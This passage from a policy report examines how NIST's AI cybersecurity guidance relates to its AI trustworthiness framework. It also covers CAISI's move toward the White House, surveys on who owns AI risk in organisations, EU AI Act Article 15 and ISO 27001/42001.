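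Breaking contract rules can be expensive. In May 2025, Raytheon and another company agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle the Justice Department's allegations that Raytheon had failed to implement required security controls on a system it used for 29 defence contracts and subcontracts. The companies did not admit liability. The case did not involve AI, but a contractor that falsely certified its AI security could face the same kind of claim.

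The 2026 act also covers more than security. Under Section 1533, the department must develop a standard way to assess its AI models by June 2027, including their performance, security and "compliance with ethical principles". It then has until January 2028 to assess its major systems, which the act defines as those with at least 500 users a year in the department, according to Basumallik and colleagues. They warn that this leaves out systems with few users, some of which could be among the most powerful. According to Lawfare, Section 6602 requires intelligence agencies to track qualities of their AI including fairness, safety and transparency.

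The act for fiscal 2027 could add more. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The act does not appear to have become law by early December. The Senate committee's text has sections on security standards for the department's AI agents, a bill of materials for AI, and insider threats at large AI contractors (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). A House subcommittee proposed what would be the department's first programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities (Brown, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*).

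The section on agents could matter most to NIST, since its own agent overlay is due last. If the department has to write standards first, its contractors may be following them before NIST publishes its overlay. Basumallik and colleagues also think the 2027 act could include another attempt to override state AI laws, after Congress dropped one from the 2026 act. Depending on its wording, such a provision could remove the Texas credit for following NIST's framework, along with Colorado's new rules.

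### What an auditor can check

An auditor can ask for different evidence under each document. The table uses the benefits office's two AI systems.

| Document | What the auditor checks | Example | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | Whether the office has implemented a control | Under AC-06, compare the assistant's permissions with the approved list, then see whether it can open a forbidden file | The assistant may misuse a file it is allowed to open |
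| CSF 2.0 | Whether the office has achieved an outcome | Under PR.AA-05, look at the access policy, the reviews and what the office did about problems | Another auditor might want stronger evidence |
| AI RMF | Whether the office examined a possible harm and gave reasons for its decision | Under MEASURE 2.11, recalculate the claim sorter's delays by age group and see who accepted the difference | The difference may still be unfair |

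SP 800-53 has the most developed audit method. In SP 800-53A, NIST breaks each control into small statements, and an assessor marks each one "satisfied" or "other than satisfied" after examining documents, interviewing staff or testing the system. For the CSF, inspectors general rate agencies on a five-level scale, from improvised to fully optimised practices, and normally treat the fourth level as effective. That rating takes more judgment, but it can show that an agency manages its safeguards badly even when it has all the right ones.

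NIST provides no standard audit method or rating scale for the AI RMF, but an auditor can still check a good deal. In the hiring example, the delivery company's second model selected women at 88% of the rate for men. An auditor could repeat the calculation, confirm that the company set its 80% limit before seeing the result, and check that somebody approved the remaining gap. The auditor could not use the AI RMF to determine whether 80% was the right limit.

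Security controls have a milder version of the same problem. An assessor can easily confirm that the benefits office scans for flaws as often as it promised under RA-05, but needs judgment to say whether that is often enough. FedRAMP deals with this by setting many values, such as scan frequency, for cloud companies. OMB could similarly set minimum tests for particular uses of federal AI, such as comparing error rates by age for systems that affect benefits. Those tests would be about as easy to audit as a scanning schedule, though officials would first have to agree on the limits.

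### Who uses them now?

There are no published figures on how many organisations use the draft Cyber AI Profile or the overlay outline. Thousands of people joined NIST's discussion group, but joining does not mean their employers had adopted anything. Farmer and Abutouq, lawyers who wrote about the draft Profile for the firm Wilson Elser, recommend that businesses compare their AI policies and incident plans with the available guidance now, but they give no examples of companies that have done so.

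Use of the finished frameworks is hard to measure too. NIST doesn't certify or register organisations that follow the CSF or the AI RMF, so there is no official count. In February 2020, six years after the CSF first appeared, the Government Accountability Office found that most of the nine federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure sectors had no way to determine how widely those sectors used it. Agencies' use of SP 800-53 is much better documented, because FISMA requires annual reviews. NIST could collect some early evidence on the use of its AI drafts by asking commenters on the next versions whether they have applied the current ones, to which systems, and what they changed as a result.

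## Are security and trustworthiness being managed apart?

NIST counts security as part of AI trustworthiness, but its documents on security are largely separate from those on the other parts, such as fairness, reliability and transparency. The staff who write these documents work together more than the texts suggest. Many organisations that use AI have not settled who is responsible for its risks, but there is little evidence on whether their security and fairness teams work separately.

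### Separate documents, partly by choice

Commenters on the 2025 concept paper broadly supported building the Cyber AI Profile on CSF 2.0, according to NIST's slides for the April 2025 workshop. Some also wanted the AI RMF built in, and there was interest in mapping the CSF, the AI RMF and the Privacy Framework to one another. NIST held a workshop discussion on how the CSF and the AI RMF might interact, and listed mappings to its other frameworks as possible content for the Profile.

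The draft Profile still has no mapping to the AI RMF, partly because NIST is revising that document. NIST also kept the two separate deliberately by limiting the Profile to cybersecurity. A mapping would help the benefits office find the AI RMF's fairness tests, but its security programme would still not include them.

NIST does not consistently separate security from trustworthiness. At both workshops it put the AI RMF at the top of a list headed "NIST Cybersecurity-focused work on AI", although most of the AI RMF is not about cybersecurity. The same list includes Dioptra, NIST's software for testing AI systems for trustworthy characteristics in general. A security manager who saw the list could reasonably conclude that the AI RMF is a security document and give it to a team with no experience of testing for bias.

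### Who does what inside NIST

Four groups do most of the work. Three of them are in the same part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory (ITL).

| Group | Place in NIST | Main work on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Cybersecurity Division, including the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | ITL | Cyber AI Profile |
| Security Engineering and Risk Management Group | ITL | SP 800-53 and COSAiS |
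| AI RMF team | ITL | The AI RMF and its profiles |
| CAISI | A separate centre within NIST | Tests of advanced models, agent security, guidelines on misuse |

CAISI is the newest body. In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI, a "pro-innovation, pro-science" centre. Its evaluations were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). Carvao (2025), writing the next day, thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. He found it somewhat contradictory for Lutnick to promise that CAISI would uphold national security standards without limiting innovators by them.

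Lutnick gave CAISI five tasks, which NIST listed at its January 2026 workshop:

- evaluate American and foreign AI systems, including security weaknesses and foreign influence;
- make voluntary testing agreements with AI developers;
- develop best practices for AI security with other parts of NIST;
- coordinate evaluations with other federal agencies;
- guard against burdensome foreign regulation and promote American standards.

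The list does not include fairness, privacy or transparency. NIST (2026) described a similar division to its advisory committee in March. CAISI's focus areas included deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries, while ITL's included changing how NIST measures trustworthiness.

NIST's organisation only partly separates security from trustworthiness. The two teams that write the security documents are also in ITL, and one of them works on privacy as well, which is another of the AI RMF's trustworthiness characteristics. NIST set up its Cybersecurity, Privacy, and AI Program to help organisations adapt how they manage cybersecurity and privacy risks.

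CAISI's work is also broader than security. Its evaluation of DeepSeek's models covered censorship, cost and adoption as well as hijacking. A model that repeats a government's official line may be working as its developer intended, with no attacker involved. CAISI therefore examines some failures of trustworthiness. But it chooses them for their importance to national security and competition with China, and none of its five tasks would lead it to test a hiring model for bias against women.

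### How closely the teams work together

NIST brought the groups together at an event in January 2026. Barbara Cuthill, a leader of the Cyber AI Profile project, chaired a panel with Martin Stanley on the AI RMF, Maia Hamin on CAISI, Apostol Vassilev on attacks against machine learning, and Harold Booth on Dioptra and secure software development. Victoria Pillitteri presented the overlays later that morning. NIST wrote afterwards that the projects "work together and inform one another's efforts".

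The documents are better evidence of coordination than a panel, which proves only that the speakers know about each other's projects. Vassilev, lead author of the 2025 attack taxonomy, also explained the overlay method with Pillitteri, and Hamin is lead author of the taxonomy's draft replacement. According to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), Pillitteri said in May 2026 that her team and CAISI had begun developing overlay guidance together. The overlay for agents should benefit most from this work, because CAISI has run the hijacking tests and collected the public comments on agent security.

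The AI RMF team also takes part. In April 2025 Stanley spoke in the discussion of the two frameworks and then chaired a panel on using AI for attack and defence. But the closest cooperation visible from outside is among security staff. NIST has published no comparable joint work by the overlay and AI RMF teams, such as a shared set of tests for a hiring model. That may be one reason the overlay outline has only a brief warning about bias.

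### CAISI moves closer to the White House

CAISI's place within NIST has become less certain in 2026. When Lutnick created it, NIST (2025) said it would stay within the agency and work regularly with ITL's AI programmes. In April 2026, CAISI's director lost the job within days of getting it. In July, Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the next director, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had become acting head.

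The administration then planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help run CAISI. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed why CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

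By November, CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics feared that politics could influence CAISI's findings, or that the White House could mute them to please the industry. Others thought the move might bring the centre more prominence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

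Raman now heads both organisations, which formally ties CAISI more closely to the rest of NIST. But if CAISI's senior staff answer to the White House, their priorities may come from there, and the overlay team could find it harder to get their time for the agent overlay. The reports don't name the three officials or say whether any of them works on that overlay.

ABC News also reported that CAISI, now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had stopped publishing its research. In August, Congress had begun to ask why reports on the safety of particular AI systems had stopped appearing. On November 24, however, CAISI asked for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Such guidance can improve future tests, but the benefits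 office can't use it to find out which current models are easiest to hijack.

### Who is responsible for AI risk in organisations?

NIST has repeatedly heard that AI and cybersecurity specialists share little professional background. According to its summary for the January 2026 workshop, their training overlaps little, they use different terms, and they play different roles in managing risk. Participants in the 2025 online sessions described a tension between pressure to adopt AI quickly and uncertainty about who owned the risk. They wanted AI and security staff to work in cross-functional teams.

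The difference in vocabulary can cause practical trouble. A security engineer may call a model "robust" if it resists an attacker, while a data scientist may mean that it still works when the data changes. If the water company's engineer and data scientist both report that the pump model is robust, a manager may think they confirmed the same thing, when the engineer may have tested it with altered sensor readings and the data scientist with a new type of pump.

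At the first workshop, participants generally agreed that AI risk affected the whole organisation and belonged in its existing management structures. NIST also recorded calls for education to close the gap between AI and cybersecurity experts. At the second, NIST heard about AI governance bodies drawn from several departments and about new posts such as chief AI officer, though accountability was still unsettled.

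These accounts come from people who chose to attend events about AI and cybersecurity. NIST did not publish how many of them had each problem, and specialists in fairness or civil rights may have had less reason to attend. The comments are good evidence that the problems exist, but not of how common they are.

McKinsey's global AI survey, conducted in July 2024 and published in March 2025, covered 1,491 people in 101 countries. Among those whose organisations used AI, 28% said the chief executive oversaw AI governance and 17% said the board did. On average, respondents reported two leaders in charge. In a 2025 PwC survey of about 300 US executives, 56% said technology teams (IT, engineering, data and AI) led their organisation's work on responsible AI.

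Both results could be true of the same company, since a chief executive can oversee work that engineers lead. Neither result shows who would notice that the claim sorter was delaying older people's payments, or who could order a fix.

AuditBoard, which sells risk management software, asked more directly about obstacles in a 2025 survey of more than 400 risk and audit professionals in North America, the UK and Germany. Only 25% said that their organisation had fully implemented an AI governance programme. Unclear ownership was the most common obstacle, at 44%, followed by a lack of expertise at 39%. AuditBoard has a commercial interest in finding gaps in governance, but fewer than 15% of respondents blamed a lack of tools, a result that doesn't help it sell software.

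All three surveys asked about AI governance in general. A company with unclear ownership of AI risk, where nobody is responsible for it, has a different problem from one whose strong security and fairness teams never meet. A better survey would describe a specific failure, such as a model that suddenly rejects more women, and ask which team would investigate and whom it would tell.

Federal agencies separate the two roles by design. FISMA requires a senior information security officer, and OMB requires a chief AI officer. At the benefits office, one official would authorise the claim sorter as an information system, while the chief AI officer could waive the minimum practices for high-impact AI. OMB also requires larger agencies to have an AI governance board that includes cybersecurity officials, so the two sides can coordinate there. How well that works depends on whether the board examines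 individual systems or only approves general policy.

### Should they have separate tracks?

The Hacking Policy Council, a group concerned with security research and the reporting of software flaws, wants NIST to keep security flaws distinct from problems such as bias or false answers. It argued in its comments on the draft Profile that organisations find, confirm, fix and disclose the two differently, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which runs the group.

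The point about disclosure is strong, because a single policy for security flaws and unfair treatment would serve one group of people badly. If a researcher discovers how to make the benefits assistant reveal other people's files, the office should usually fix the flaw before publishing it, so that criminals cannot use it. If the researcher discovers that the claim sorter delays older people, secrecy protects nobody from an attacker, and the people affected may need to know at once so that they can appeal.

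The council's argument supports separate procedures more than separate teams, because somebody first has to work out which kind of problem has occurred. In the hiring example, a thief altered 25 interview results and the model began to reject one college's graduates. An analyst who saw only the change in selection rates might call it bias, adjust the model and leave the thief with a working password. A security team that found no intruder behind a sudden rise in rejections might close the case, even if the cause was a badly chosen set of new training records. A joint review at the start would help prevent both mistakes.

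The Cybersecurity Coalition, which the same center runs, asked NIST to explain more clearly how the Profile, the AI RMF, SP 800-53 and the Privacy Framework work together, and to align them so that companies can use them more easily. The two sets of comments are compatible, because NIST could define security flaws and bias separately, as the council wants, and still show which team should do what when a system has both.

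A more practical argument for separate tracks is that security teams already have staff, budgets and routines. If NIST also asked these teams to judge whether a hiring model was fair, they might do it badly or neglect their main job. The Center for Democracy & Technology made a similar point when it accepted the narrow scope of NIST's misuse guidelines.

Managing security and trustworthiness separately can duplicate work, though. Both require the delivery company to keep an inventory of its models, record where the training data came from, and run tests after each update. Two teams that do not coordinate may each ask the same supplier for this information in different formats. A shared inventory and a common supplier questionnaire would remove much of the duplication, even if different specialists used the answers.

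Auditors can check both security controls and fairness, though security controls have the advantage of an existing guide to testing them, as Pillitteri and Vassilev point out. This is a difference of degree, because an auditor can still check fairness results against limits that a company has set.

Keeping the security guidance separate could protect it from disputes over the subjects that the White House told NIST to remove from the AI RMF. NIST does not appear to have made this political argument in public. Politics is also unlikely to be the original reason for the separation, because the Cyber AI Profile's scope was already clear before the White House gave that instruction.

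Separation gives the security work only limited protection. The executive order on "Super Intelligence" renamed both security projects, and CAISI's difficulties show that an organisation focused on security can attract political attention too. The security documents have not moved noticeably faster either, since NIST has also missed its target dates for those. Separation may also leave the rest of the AI RMF with fewer defenders, because companies that depend on the security guidance would have less reason to object if NIST cut the material on fairness.

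Another worry is that organisations will spend their effort on whatever is compulsory. A federal office short of money will put SP 800-53 ahead of the voluntary AI RMF, though OMB's rules for high-impact AI still require it to assess effects on people. Private companies are subject to employment and consumer laws, but often have no equivalent of a security assessment that would make them look for unfairness in advance.

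McKinsey's later survey, of 1,993 people in mid-2025, offers a little evidence about which AI risks organisations try to reduce. Inaccuracy had most often caused harm, and it was also among the risks organisations most often worked on. The inability to explain a model's results was the second most common cause of harm, but it was not among those risks. So companies work on more than security, but they neglect some trustworthiness problems they have already experienced. The survey cannot show whether separate frameworks are the cause, and explaining a model's decision may simply be harder than checking its accuracy.

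### One duty in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers some of these subjects together. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their life. Robustness includes resilience to errors and faults that no attacker caused, while cybersecurity includes defences against data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. A company that supplies a recruitment model would have to deal with both a poisoned interview record and an ordinary change in who applies.

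The supplier is responsible for all of this and has to complete one conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. That makes each team less likely to assume the other has dealt with a problem. An engineer investigating a drop in accuracy has to consider both an attack and a fault as possible causes, because the same article covers them.

Article 15 combines security with only part of trustworthiness. It deals with bias only when a system keeps learning after release and its biased outputs could affect its later inputs. Article 10 contains the main duty to look for bias in training data, and Article 14 covers human oversight. The delivery company's model could be secure and accurate overall but still reject too many women with career breaks, so its supplier would have to use several articles to find the problem.

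The EU holds the supplier legally responsible for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together, but it also divides the technical work. The European Commission asked standards bodies to cover the three as separate subjects. A supplier can use certain cybersecurity certificates, or compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, to show that it meets the security part of Article 15. These routes avoid duplicate testing, but they also allow a security team to finish its part without much contact with the people measuring accuracy.

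No one has yet seen how well this works in practice. Article 15 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone it until December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

### Two ISO standards with one structure

The international standard ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for managing AI. Independent auditors can certify an organisation to either standard. The AI standard requires an organisation to assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society, which goes well beyond confidentiality, integrity and availability.

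The two standards share the same main clauses, on subjects such as leadership, planning, internal audits and improvement, so the delivery company could run one audit programme and one regular management review for both. It would still carry out a security assessment, covering the recruiter's stolen password, and an AI assessment, covering the women whom the model wrongly rejected. The same managers would see both sets of results and decide how to divide the money.

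Certification shows that a company has a working system for managing risks, but it doesn't prove that a particular model is secure or fair. Neither standard requires a company to adopt the other. ISO/IEC 27001 dates from 2005 and is much better established, so a company whose customers ask only for a security certificate may adopt only that standard.

NIST has already modelled its Privacy Framework on the CSF so that organisations could use the two together, while recognising that people can suffer privacy harm without a security breach. Giving the AI RMF the same structure as CSF 2.0 would be a large change and would disrupt organisations that already use the current categories. NIST could get part of the benefit with a smaller change by recommending, in both the Cyber AI Profile and the revised AI RMF, one joint review before an AI system goes into use. The person who accepts the security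 risk and the person who accepts the risk to the people the system affects would meet, review the same test results and agree who will investigate if the system later behaves strangely.
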